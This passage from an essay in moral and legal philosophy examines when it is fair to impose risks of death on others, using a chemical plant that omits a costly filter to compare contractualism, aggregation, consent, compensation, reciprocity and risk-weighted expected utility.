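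The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Simons discusses, thinks that ordinary attitudes to driving count against Scanlon's verdict. Lower speed limits on fast roads would save many lives, and higher limits mainly let people arrive sooner. Even so, few people believe that governments have a duty to impose a national limit of 50 miles an hour. Norcross argues that if convenience can outweigh deaths on the roads, then preventing some finite number of headaches would justify killing an innocent person, and he accepts this conclusion.

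Contractualists can answer that each driver runs a slightly higher risk and gets home earlier, so she can weigh the two for herself, as the car buyer does. This answer is convincing for a motorway, where almost everyone in danger is also travelling. Simons widened Norcross's example to include fast roads through residential areas, because many of the people killed there do not realistically benefit from the speed. To defend the speed limit to a pedestrian who never drives, a contractualist has to decide whether to compare the drivers' convenience with the pedestrian's death or with her small chance of dying, and contractualists disagree about that.

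Simons also gives an example that seems to favour contractualists. Louise drives a full bus on Monday and has a single passenger on Tuesday. If the care she owes depends on the total expected harm, she may drive faster on Tuesday, yet surely the lone passenger is entitled to as much care as anyone on the full bus. Contractualists get this result directly, because they hold that each passenger's claim to safety is the same however many others are on board.

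The example is less of a problem for cost-benefit analysis than it looks, though. A full bus has more people to injure, but also more who want to get home. If the passengers bear all the danger and get all the benefit of a quick journey, total danger and total benefit rise together, so the best speed is the same on both days. The lone passenger loses out only if someone else gains from the speed, such as a bus company that wants to run more services with fewer drivers.

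### When numbers count

The swimmers are still a problem for a theory that compares people one at a time. Each of the three would die if not rescued, so their objections are equally strong, and it may seem that the rescuer could just as well toss a coin.

Scanlon's answer depends on the second swimmer in the pair. With only one person on each side, their claims would balance. If the rescuer still treats the sides as balanced after the second swimmer appears, she gives no weight to saving his life, and he can object to that on his own behalf. A principle that no one could reasonably reject must therefore require her to save the two. Critics can reply that his claim tips the balance only because the claim of the other swimmer in the pair is already there, which looks a lot like adding the two claims together. Scanlon's argument still reaches the right answer without supposing that two deaths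 are worse *for* anybody than one.

The harder cases involve harms that differ in size but not by much. Suppose a rescuer can either save one life or prevent a hundred people from losing both legs. Death is worse than losing both legs, so a strict comparison of individuals favours saving the one person, even against a million amputations. Scanlon did not find this plausible and was inclined to let smaller harms count together when each is serious enough to be relevant to the larger one. Philosophers now call this position limited aggregation. It implies that preventing a hundred people from losing their legs may outweigh saving one life, but preventing interruptions to football matches never does, however many there are.

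Accepting limited aggregation means conceding a good deal to cost-benefit analysis. When the harms on each side are similarly serious, the official may count people more or less as the analyst does. Keating seems to allow this, since he says that fairness forbids *unrestricted* aggregation and that a serious harm may be weighed only against something of comparable importance.

The concession also creates a problem of its own. Suppose losing a hand is serious enough to compete with death, and a broken finger is serious enough to compete with losing a hand, but a broken finger is too minor to compete with death. An official can prevent only one of the following:

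- one death
- 100 lost hands
- 100,000 broken fingers

The lost hands together outweigh the death, and the broken fingers together outweigh the lost hands. But the death outweighs the broken fingers, because broken fingers do not count against a life, however many there are. So whichever option she picks, one of the others beats it.

Cost-benefit analysis cannot produce a circular ranking like this, because it puts everything on one scale. But anyone who adopts a single scale to avoid the circularity has to accept something close to Norcross's conclusion that enough headaches outweigh a life. Both positions have an implication that most people would rather avoid, and I suspect every theory of aggregation does.

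### Why avoiding harm comes first

If people's conceptions of the good differ so much, a rule about risk needs a way to decide whose loss is more serious. Keating answers that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits.

Keating defines harm narrowly. The central cases are conditions that impair normal human functioning, such as blindness, paralysis, chronic pain or the loss of a limb. Many philosophers say instead that something harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was or would otherwise have been. On Keating's account, blindness is a harm even to someone born blind, who has never been better off. Losing money, a race or a lover is a cost and usually not a harm. He points out that most people would rather break a little finger than have a competitor bankrupt them. Even so, a businessman may drive a rival out of business by fair means but may not break the rival's finger.

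Grave injury is bad for people with almost any aims, because it damages the abilities they need to pursue them. The value of a benefit depends more on what a person's aims are. Extraordinary hand-eye coordination is indispensable to a tennis champion but mostly wasted on a law professor. Some benefits are an imposition, as when a musician plays beautifully under someone's bedroom window and then sends her a bill. So people with different conceptions of the good who seek terms they can all accept will share a strong reason to avoid grave injury, but will often have no common reason to want what the risky activity produces.

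The argument is weakest where it claims that benefits serve only some ends. Income is on Rawls's list of primary goods because it is useful for nearly everything, and the same is true of electricity, schooling and clean water. Keating rightly observes that even great wealth can get in the way of authentic relationships, but this doesn't show that most people have no use for money. His comparison of how much difference the benefit and the harm make is stronger. An extra $100 hardly changes what a comfortable shareholder can do with his life, whereas death ends everything a resident could do with hers. That comparison could favor the money if it were keeping a poor family fed.

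Keating also appeals to American law, which in many areas gives more weight to harms than to benefits. People have a general duty not to expose strangers to unreasonable risks, but no general duty to rescue them. They must not defraud others, but they may often keep useful information to themselves. The Constitution has a clause about property the government takes from people, but none about windfalls its projects bring them.

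He admits that these examples are "knotty", because each also involves other distinctions. The rule about rescue probably helps him least. A drowning man whom a passer-by ignores dies, which is a serious harm and not just a missed benefit. The rule separates causing harm from allowing it, not harms from benefits.

Neither of these two distinctions favors the people exposed to a risk when the benefit of the risky activity is itself a life. Suppose the plant makes a medicine, and the money its owner saves on the filter pays for supplies to patients who could not otherwise afford them. Ten residents die each year because of the emissions, and forty patients survive who would otherwise have died. Keating's argument gives the residents no priority over the patients, because staying alive serves both groups' ends equally and, by his own definition, illness and death are harms to the patients too.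 With lives on both sides, even limited aggregation would let the official compare the numbers, which favor the forty patients over the ten residents.

Keating appears to accept something like this. In his 2025 reply to critics, he allows emergency vehicles to impose greater risks on other road users than those users impose in return, because ambulances and fire engines serve especially important ends. So his priority is best understood as a priority of urgent interests over less urgent ones, whether those interests count for or against imposing the risk. That priority explains why entertainment and modest dividends cannot justify deaths. A different argument is needed to show that the residents have a stronger claim than the patients because the plant would be killing the residents and only failing to save the patients.

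### The plant and its distant shareholders

Suppose instead that the plant makes something less useful, and that its shareholders are 1.5 million people who live far away. Leaving out the $150 million filter gives each of them an extra $100 a year.

The owner must be able to justify this to a resident. He can't tell her that she will gain more than she loses, because the gains go to other people. He also can't appeal to a purpose she shares with the shareholders, as the expedition leader could with his climbers. He can tell her that the total is $50 million higher, but she can ask why that should matter to her. Under Scanlon's test, he would have to show that some shareholder's objection to paying for the filter is at least as strong as her objection to going without it.

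Whether he can do so depends on how we describe what she stands to lose. One description is that about ten residents will die each year, while no shareholder loses more than $100. The plant is then like the transmitter room with ten technicians in it, and having a hundred times as many shareholders would make no difference. But beforehand, each resident has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, which she would pay $100 to remove. On that description, her objection seems about as strong as a shareholder's, and comparing individuals gives no grounds for rejecting the plant.

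Keating also argues, independently of this comparison, that fairness generally requires those who profit from a risk to bear its burdens. Sometimes they can do this afterward, by paying compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged the dock when waves drove the ship against it. The court held that the shipowner was entitled to keep the ship there but had to pay for the damage. Keating thinks this was right because damaging the dock was the cheapest way to save the ship and the payment fully compensated the dock owner.

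A plant owner can't do the same for a resident who has died. Keating concludes that where the harm is grave and irreparable, the terms on which the owner imposes the risk must be fair from the start. He thinks those terms will often require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis does. Giving residents a share of the savings might also make the terms fairer, although no share can compensate those who die.

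The number of people who own the plant also matters, though cost-benefit analysis would ignore it. If the plant had fifteen owners instead of 1.5 million, the filter would cost each of them $10 million a year. Comparing individuals by the money they lose would then give a handful of very rich people a much stronger objection than 1.5 million small investors had, which seems perverse. Keating can avoid this because he compares how urgent people's interests are, and a man who is still rich after losing $10 million can do nearly everything he wants.

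The same reasoning could help the owner in other circumstances. Suppose the plant makes heating fuel, and the savings go to poor households who would otherwise be dangerously cold in winter. The total could be the same, but some beneficiaries would now have the same kind of objection as the residents.

### Doubts about taking Rawls into tort law

Zipursky admires much of Keating's use of Rawls but thinks Keating is not entitled to borrow Rawls's maximin reasoning. Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Keating argued similarly that businesses should compensate people injured by the accidents typical of their activities, even when the businesses took every reasonable precaution, because the loss devastates one unlucky person and could be shared by the many who benefit from the activity.

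Zipursky objects that maximin ignores probabilities. People behind Rawls's veil don't know any, but people choosing rules for accidents do, and someone who ignores them looks "incredibly risk-averse". Suppose drivers can either pay an extra $1,000 for each car and receive full compensation for every accident, or buy the cheaper car and accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of an uncompensated loss of $1 million. The expected loss is only $10. Under maximin, they should pay the $1,000, and should pay even $900,000 if that were the price, because maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. Zipursky thinks an ordinary buyer might well prefer the cheaper car.

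This is a strong objection to using maximin for accidents, but contractualists can drop maximin and keep Scanlon's test, which doesn't involve choosing behind a veil of ignorance. They still need to explain how much a small probability of disaster should count.

Some also doubt that Rawls's theory is about the right subject. Ripstein, in *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort*, notes that *A Theory of Justice* does not discuss justice between persons, which Aristotle called corrective justice, though Ripstein draws on Rawls for his own account of tort. Zipursky thinks that tort law is mainly about how to respond to wrongs, while Rawls was assessing whole political systems. He doubts that an argument from fairness can settle both which risks people may run and who should pay for the injuries. He adds that many negligence cases arise from lapses. A driver who looks away from the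 road for a moment has not decided how much risk to impose on anybody.

These are mostly reasons to doubt that Rawls can explain existing tort law, and they give the plant's owner little defense. He decided how much risk to impose, and the residents can ask him to justify it whether or not a court is the right place for that.

Felipe Jiménez raised a different problem in a 2025 commentary on Keating's book *Reasonableness and Risk* (2022). Some legal philosophers, including Ripstein and Ernest Weinrib, derive people's rights from the idea that nobody is in charge of anybody else, without appealing to the interests those rights protect. According to Keating's summary, Jiménez says that Keating instead treats legal institutions as instruments for protecting people's interests, and that this leaves a lasting tension between those interests and the legal rights meant to serve them.

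Keating replied that Jiménez is "fundamentally correct". Legal rules have to be administrable by courts and guide huge numbers of people, so they may oversimplify and sometimes may even have to serve their aims indirectly. Keating resists only the suggestion that he must choose between Ripstein's approach and treating law as a mere tool. He uses speed limits to explain why. If every driver must obey the same limit, drivers impose equal risks on one another whether the limit is 55 miles an hour or 100. A legislature therefore can't use the idea of equality to pick a limit. It has to consider why people drive, how much those purposes matter and how much danger they are worth.

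Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can use Keating's concession. A legislature could agree with him about what people owe one another and still tell its regulators to compare total costs and benefits, because it expected this to prevent a greater number of grave injuries than a vaguer instruction to be reasonable. Contractualism alone is not enough to determine whether that expectation is correct, because the answer depends on how regulators and companies behave.

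## The case for consent and for rights against being put at risk

An official can apply Scanlon's test to the chemical plant without speaking to any resident. Defenders of consent think the most important step is asking the residents for permission. In their view, a person's body and life belong to her, so others may not put them at risk without her consent, even if harm is very unlikely.

Medical law treats the body this way. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon had permission to operate on a patient's right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, he examined her left ear properly for the first time, found it more diseased, and operated on it instead. Keating thinks the surgeon's decision was reasonable and well-intentioned, but that he still wronged her because she had a right to decide who could operate on her and for what. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*,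 disputes much of Keating's theory but does not dispute this, and adds that requiring permission is meant to stop doctors from imposing their own judgement on patients.

The same thought seems to extend to risk. Suppose a man has a revolver with 100,000 chambers and one bullet, and a stranger offers him $150 to point it at his sleeping neighbour and pull the trigger once. The neighbour would value avoiding that risk at $100, so the man gains more than she loses. Hardly anyone would think this settles whether he may do it. Yet the owner who leaves out the $150 million filter imposes the same risk on each of a million people and saves $150 per person.

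The owner can point out that he is not targeting anyone, that his plant makes something useful, and that roughly 999,990 residents will get through the year unhurt. It is hard to say what he has done to those residents, whereas the surgeon did something to his patient's ear.

### A risk that never causes harm

Thomas Rowe gives an example with only one potential victim. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement, who never notices her. Philosophers call this a pure risk. Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* (2024) defines a pure risk as one that does not lead to the harm in question and that the potential victims are unaware of. Most people think Beth wronged Adam, but they disagree about why.

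One answer is that the risk itself harmed him. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, raised the question with cases such as a driver speeding down a street where children are playing. She argued that risk harms people because it frustrates their preference not to be in danger. On her view, the plant slightly harms all million residents, besides killing about ten of them.

Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, replies that a risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests in the way a harm must. He argues that this holds whether "risk" means someone's state of belief or an objective chance. Adam's evening goes exactly as it would have if Beth had taken a taxi. Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, also denies that imposing a risk is a form of harm, and adds that ordinary facts and scientific knowledge do not settle how large a risk is. For example, the chance of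 death may be 1 in 100,000 among all residents but 1 in 1,000 among asthmatics living downwind, and the same resident may belong to both groups.

Stefánsson answers Rowe with the example of a woman whose heart condition could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress and never learns of the condition. He argues that, on a suitable understanding of objective probability, a pure risk like hers can be a harm. She does seem worse off than she would have been with a healthy heart. But even if Stefánsson is right, the harm view may not explain much about Beth. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a small range of the cases where it matters morally. Either way, its moral importance must come from something else.

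The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks the right against being put at risk comes from autonomy, a person's ability to shape her own life by choosing among acceptable options. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe paths. Oberdiek accepts that an unnoticed risk may not affect her body or her experiences, but says it diminishes her "normative life".

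This fits the residents fairly well. Before the plant opened, they could live in their own homes free of its emissions, and now they can avoid the emissions only by moving. It also explains why consent makes such a difference, since a person who chooses a risk exercises her autonomy. The account fits Adam less well, because he walked where he wanted to and arrived safely. A reviewer in Jotwell thought Oberdiek did not adequately explain how risk reduces autonomy. Oberdiek could answer that a route is not safe if someone survives it by luck, but that assumes an option can be unavailable to a person who takes it and comes to no harm.

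There is a simpler explanation, which does not require finding anything that Adam lost. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, and that this is plausible whatever makes the act wrong. A surgeon who operates without checking which ear the patient agreed to risks operating without consent. He acts wrongly even if he picks the right ear, and even if a mistake would have done the patient good. In the same way, Beth wrongs Adam because she might have run him over. Rowe too allows that a risk can be wrongful without being harmful, and Rowe returned to the subject in his 2025 article *What Is Wrong with Imposing Risk of Harm?*

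This explanation of the wrong doesn't settle how much it matters that Adam was lucky. Jeremy Waldron imagined two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who are careless in exactly the same way. Fate causes a terrible injury and Fortune hurts nobody. Keating thinks they differ only in luck and compares negligence law to a lottery. Papayannis objects that Fate did something quite different, because he injured someone. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) would let the people Fortune endangered sue as well. They argue that exposing a person to a foreseeable, unreasonable risk wrongs her whatever its consequences, and that courts should stop requiring proof of harm.

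Under that rule, all million residents could sue the owner, but they would still have to show that the risk was unreasonable, and the owner would use his figures to defend himself.

### The problem of paralysis

A right not to be put at risk without consent would be very hard to live by. A driver would need permission from every pedestrian on her route, and a family heating its house would need permission from everyone who breathes the fumes from its flue or could be hurt if its boiler exploded. In *Imposing Risks* (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used the example of lighting a gas stove to make coffee, which puts the neighbours at a very small risk of death. If any neighbour could forbid acts like this, people could do very little, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

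Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins from strong individual rights. In chapter 4, he asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, and finds that the natural-rights tradition has no ready answer. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid anything above a fixed amount, but the limit would have to be very low, because the tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a one in a billion chance of death is equivalent to losing a penny, so a limit that forbids the theft would also forbid much ordinary cooking.

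In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Sune Holm examined two possible solutions to this problem. The first is a probability threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. A threshold just above 1 in 100,000 a year would permit the plant. It would also permit a hundred more plants in the same valley, though together they would give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying every year. The threshold also ignores purpose, so it would allow the man with the revolver to fire at his neighbour for fun if the gun had enough chambers to make the risk small enough.

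The second response is to deny that rights are absolute. Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which can be justified, from violating it, which cannot. Papayannis describes a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a sick child to hospital. If the child is ill enough and the streets are empty enough, he may be justified, even though he takes less care than pedestrians are entitled to. But an infringement still creates a duty to compensate. If lighting a stove to make coffee exposes each neighbour to a one in a billion chance of death, the cook owes each of them a penny, and delivering the pennies would cost far more than the coffee. Holm concludes that the problem of paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies and why it matters morally.

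Unlike someone using a stove, the plant's owner knows who lives nearby and could write to all of them. But needing everybody's agreement gives each resident a veto. Even if each resident is 99.999% likely to accept the owner's offer, and they decide independently, the chance that all million accept is only about 1 in 22,000. And if everyone else has signed for $100, the last resident can demand almost $50 million before buying the filter becomes cheaper for the owner, which most people would call extortion rather than an exercise of her rights.

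Defenders of consent therefore usually accept that something else can sometimes take its place.

### Agreement that people never gave

Locke held that someone merely travelling along a country's highway tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. On this reasoning, the residents consent to the emissions by staying. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by remaining on board when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

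Tacit consent is convincing when a person knows what her conduct means and could easily have done otherwise. A newcomer who reads the emission figures and then buys a house near the plant for $5,000 less than she would pay elsewhere comes close to agreeing to the risk. Her neighbour, who already owned a house there when the plant opened, may have lost the same $5,000 in its value and would also have to pay to move, and the children on the street had no say in where they live. Treating the neighbour's failure to move as consent also assumes what the plant's owner has to prove, that he was entitled to make her choose between accepting the risk and leaving her home.

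Hypothetical consent is the consent people would have given if asked. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious accident victim. Ronald Dworkin objected to the broader use Rawls seemed to make of it, remarking that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A person who would have sold her painting for $100 last week has not sold it, so a buyer cannot take it and leave the money.

Doctors may guess at the accident victim's wishes because she cannot answer and waiting might kill her. The plant's owner has no such excuse, since the residents can answer and he has years to plan. He would also guess wrong about the 100,000 residents who value their safety at $550 and would have refused $150.

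The owner might say instead that any reasonable resident would agree, whatever these particular residents want. That argument depends only on whether anyone could reasonably reject the terms, so it is Scanlon's test again, and the word "consent" adds nothing to it.

### Putting the plant to a vote

Democratic authorization does involve asking people. A legislature can license the plant after public hearings, or a town can hold a referendum. Unlike unanimous consent, a majority vote lets a million people reach a decision, and nobody can hold out for $50 million. Voters can also reverse the decision later, for example if the emissions turn out to be worse than the engineers expected.

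A resident who votes against the plant and loses has not consented to it. At most, she has a duty to accept the result, and whether she has that duty depends heavily on who voted. If the plant's 1.5 million distant shareholders vote alongside the million residents who breathe its emissions, the shareholders can win with 60% of the votes even if every resident votes against the plant. That result would show only that more people gain from the plant than bear its risk, which was known before the vote.

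A vote among the residents alone would carry much more weight. They would all face the same danger and could bargain over payment before voting, so each would have some reason to think about the terms as a whole. But the 900,000 who would accept $150 could still outvote the 100,000 who would refuse it. Defenders of rights compare this to a majority voting to take a kidney from an unwilling person. Supporters of majority rule can reply that majorities also set speed limits, which foreseeably lead to some deaths.

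The two decisions differ in that nearly everyone who votes for a speed limit also has to live with the danger. A vote is a more convincing substitute for consent when the winning side shares the risk. If one group regularly votes for hazards that another group has to live beside, the second group has reason to feel that other people are deciding what happens to their lives, even if every vote was counted fairly.

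### Whether payment can take the place of permission

Economists might suggest skipping these procedures and making the owner compensate anyone harmed, but Nozick found several problems with a society that permitted people to do anything to one another provided they compensated their victims afterwards. People would live in fear of having their arms broken, even if they were certain of full compensation. Those who were frightened but never attacked would get nothing, because no particular attacker would owe them anything.

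He also noticed that full compensation is not a fair price. If the owner pays each resident $100, each resident only breaks even, and the owner keeps the whole $50 million gain. In a voluntary sale, a resident could have asked for anything up to $150. If the owner imposes the risk first and pays afterwards, she can neither refuse nor bargain for a share of the gain.

Nozick accepted compensation for some risks imposed without consent, since he saw that banning all such risks would be unworkable. He also thought a community sometimes owes compensation to people it forbids to take risks with others. If it forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might hurt someone, he thought, it owes him something for the disadvantage, perhaps the cost of taxis, but it owes nothing to someone it forbids to play Russian roulette on strangers.

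Compensation can also be paid for the risk instead of the injury. David McCarthy proposed holding people liable for imposing risks, and Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his idea as a promising basis for negligence law. The plant's owner would then pay all the residents, not only the families of those who died, so the people who bear the risk would at least be paid while they are alive.

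Most legal systems respond only after an injury has occurred. Under negligence law, someone who took reasonable care owes nothing for the harm he causes, whereas under strict liability he has to pay anyway. Papayannis and Keating disagree about what the payment means in a case much like the plant's. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a cement works covered its neighbours' land with dust. It had already installed the most efficient equipment available, so only closing the works would have stopped the harm. New York law at the time called for a court order to stop the harm. The court changed the law and let the works continue, provided it paid for the damage.

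Keating calls this a conditional wrong. He thinks that once the company had taken every possible precaution, it did no wrong by running the works, but it would have done wrong by running them without paying. Papayannis objects that this makes harming people like eating in a restaurant, where customers may have whatever they like as long as they pay. A diner wrongs the owner only by leaving without paying, but Papayannis thinks a company that damages its neighbours' land has already wronged them before it refuses to pay.

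Papayannis thinks that a good reason to take a risk need not be a good reason to cause the harm. In the film *The Deer Hunter*, a prisoner plays Russian roulette with three bullets because it is his only chance of escape. He has good reason to risk killing himself, but not to kill himself. Likewise, a society may have good reason to permit blasting with explosives, but nobody has good reason to blow up a neighbour's house. So the blaster still has a duty not to harm anyone, even though he cannot be sure of fulfilling it. Papayannis asks why a person's body should have less protection against a blasting company than against a cyclist, and what compensation is supposed to put right if nobody did anything wrong.

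Keating replies that strict liability requires more of people than negligence does, because it makes them answer even for harm they could not have avoided. A price system moves resources to whoever can use them most profitably, whereas a duty of repair rests on the facts that harm is bad for the person who suffers it and that somebody's activity caused it, and it prevents the injurer from profiting at that person's expense. He finds it misleading to say that the cement company should not have caused the dust, because the court knew it could enforce a duty to do no harm by closing the works and chose not to.

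Papayannis better explains why the neighbours may feel wronged even after they are compensated. Keating describes more plainly what the court allowed. In practice they disagree less than it seems, because Papayannis also thinks that a duty not to harm does not normally justify stopping a lawful activity. Both would let the cement works keep running and require it to pay the neighbours for the harm.

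Neither view helps the owner who leaves out the filter. Atlantic Cement had no further precaution to take short of closing, and strict liability as Keating describes it assumes that the injurer has already taken reasonable care. Without that assumption, liability can work as a price. If the owner pays $10 million to the family of each of the ten people who die in a typical year, he spends $100 million, which is $50 million less than the filter would have cost. He would buy the filter if the payment rose above $15 million per death, but only because leaving it out would then cost him more.

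Keating says that when blasting kills someone, payment cannot bring him back, but it can still support the people who depended on him and keep the company from profiting. Madeleine Hayenhjelm goes further in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, making the possibility of repair a limit on which risks people may impose at all. One of her principles forbids risking harm, even of a repairable kind, on a scale that no one could realistically repair. This is appealing for disasters, but a flat ban on risking anything irreparable would forbid driving, so anyone who extends the limit to single deaths faces the problem of paralysis again.

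### Taking risks in exchange for risks

Drivers do not pay one another for the danger they cause, and few of them feel wronged by it. Fletcher thought this was because the danger is mutual. Two aircraft flying in the same area impose roughly equal risks of collision on each other, while a pilot imposes a risk on the people below that they do not impose on him. Fletcher proposed that an injured person should recover damages when the risk that injured her was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks she imposed on the defendant, and that everyone must bear other risks as part of living among other people.

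Fletcher's test does not depend on how useful the activity is. If an aircraft injured someone on the ground, a court that balances costs and benefits would deny her compensation if the flight did more good than harm, while Fletcher would compensate her. But he was writing about who should pay after an accident, not about which flights to allow. Applied to the plant, his principle gives the dead residents' families a claim against the owner, because the residents imposed no comparable risk on him, but it does not require him to install the filter.

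Strict reciprocity also excludes many exchanges of risk that seem fair. A farmer's pesticides may endanger a lorry driver whose lorry endangers the farmer, although the two risks have nothing else in common. Hansson (2003) allows such exchanges in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He begins with a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it. It is outweighed when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. So the farmer and the driver need not endanger each other equally, as long as each benefits from a society that permits both farming and haulage.

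Hansson's condition resembles Hicks's hope that the losers from one policy will gain from others, but it is much more demanding because it must hold for the particular person at risk, who can object if it does not. A resident who uses what the plant makes, works in a district that puts other people at risk, and shares in the savings may have no complaint. But if she also lives beside the incinerator and the motorway, and the savings go to distant shareholders, the owner cannot call the arrangement an exchange.

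The hardest question for this view is how wide a system to consider. The owner will want to count every benefit of industrial society, including vaccines and cheap steel, so that practically any resident comes out ahead. But the resident would have had these benefits even if he had fitted the filter. To be convincing, he would have to show that she is better off under a general rule that lets owners leave out such filters than under one that requires them.

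People who agree that risks should be mutual can still disagree about how to make them so. Keating illustrates this with two cases. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the English judges made the mill owner pay without proof of carelessness. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbour's property. The New York court required proof of negligence, partly because the neighbour was equally free to install a dangerous boiler and owe nothing if it exploded without his fault.

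Both solutions restore equality between the parties. Keating points out that *Losee* does so by inviting everyone to impose greater risks, while *Rylands* tends to limit them. The *Losee* solution benefits a neighbouring manufacturer who wants his own boiler. It does little for the residents near the chemical plant, since a retired teacher, for example, gains very little from being allowed to run one.

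The larger difficulty is that equal risks can still be too high. Suppose every household in a town burns a cheap fuel that saves it $50 a year and gives each resident a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of death. Nobody exploits anybody, since every household saves the same amount and everyone faces the same danger. But at $10 million per statistical life, each person is giving up safety worth $10,000 for a share of $50. As with Keating's speed limits, the town cannot tell from equality alone whether the risk is worth running.

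## Whose valuation of a risk counts when people value it differently

People can disagree about whether the same risk is worth taking for the same reward. If the owner of the chemical plant leaves out the $150 million filter and shares the saving equally, each resident receives $150 a year for a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of death. A resident gains from this only if she values her safety at less than $15 million per statistical life. One who values it at $10 million would pay up to $100 a year to avoid the risk, so she is $50 better off. Her neighbour, who values it at $20 million, would pay up to $200, so she is $50 worse off.

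If each household could buy the same protection for $150, the neighbour would buy it and the other woman would keep her money. But a filter on the plant protects everyone or no one, so an official deciding whether to require it must go against what one of them wants.

### Three ways to disagree without being mistaken

Both women may know the odds exactly and have thought carefully about them. They may still disagree because they want different things. The neighbour may want above all to see her young children grow up, while the other woman, whose children are adults, would like to spend the money on travel.

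People may also have the same goals but different amounts of money. Someone who earns $500,000 a year can spend $200 on safety and hardly notice, while someone who earns $20,000 might have to go without food to do so. The richer person will pay more for the same protection even if she values her life no more than the poorer one does.

The remaining explanation is their risk attitude, meaning how much weight each gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble, apart from how bad she thinks those outcomes are. Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments. One shortens the patient's life by two years for certain. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise does not shorten it. Suppose two patients agree about these probabilities and value every year of life equally, and money plays no part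 in their choice. A patient who goes by the average will choose the second treatment, because its expected loss is only 1.8 years. The other may prefer to lose two years for certain rather than risk losing eighteen. Thoma thinks that, intuitively, both choices are rational.

### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, does not represent risk attitudes separately. It assigns each outcome a utility, which measures how good that outcome is for the person, and multiplies that utility by the outcome's probability. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that adds a risk function, *r*, which represents how much the better part of a gamble matters to the person choosing.

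To apply it, one ranks the outcomes from worst to best and calls their utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. P₂ is the probability of getting at least the second-worst outcome, P₃ the probability of getting at least the third-worst, and so on. Risk-weighted expected utility is then:

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that improvement and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.64, so the person is risk-avoidant.

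For example, a gamble might have a 0.9 chance of +100 utility and a 0.1 chance of −600 utility, while refusing it has a utility of 0.

- **Expected utility:** 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−600) = +30.
- **Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p²:** −600 + 0.9² × 700 = −600 + 567 = −33.

One person therefore accepts the gamble and the other refuses it, although they agree on the outcomes and their probabilities. Squaring the probability gives the same answer as imagining two independent plays of the gamble and counting only the worse result. There is an 81% chance that both plays go well and a 19% chance that at least one goes badly, so the worse result again averages −33.

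The same function is enough to explain the disagreement about the plant. When the chance of death is very small, a person with r(p) = p² gives death about twice the weight that its probability would suggest. Someone with r(p) = √p, who is risk-inclined, gives it about half. Residents with the same ends and the same income could therefore value the filter very differently:

| Risk function | Weight given to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death | Worth of avoiding it | Result of a $150 payment |
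|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | about 0.5 in 100,000 | $50 | gains $100 |
| r(p) = p | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | gains $50 |
| r(p) = p² | about 2 in 100,000 | $200 | loses $50 |

An economist who knows only that one woman would pay $100 and the other $200 cannot tell whether they differ in their goals, their incomes or their attitudes to risk.

Buchak argues that all three attitudes in the table are rational. A person who knows how good and how likely each outcome is must still decide how to combine them, and she thinks averaging is only one way to do it. Defenders of averaging can point to repeated gambles. Someone who played the +100/−600 gamble a hundred times would have an expected gain of 3,000 and only about a 7% chance of ending up behind, so refusing it every time looks like a mistake. Even Buchak's risk-avoidant person would accept a hundred plays offered as a package. But this argument,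 like Hicks's, is weak for lethal risks, because later gains cannot make up for a death.

Some theorists don't think a new theory is necessary. As Thoma explains, expected utility theory can allow for the cautious patient if her utility rises by less with each additional year of life. But since she values all the years equally, her utility then measures something besides how much she values them. Other theorists allow that people can care about chances themselves, so that a patient can dislike a 10% chance of disaster the way she dislikes pain.

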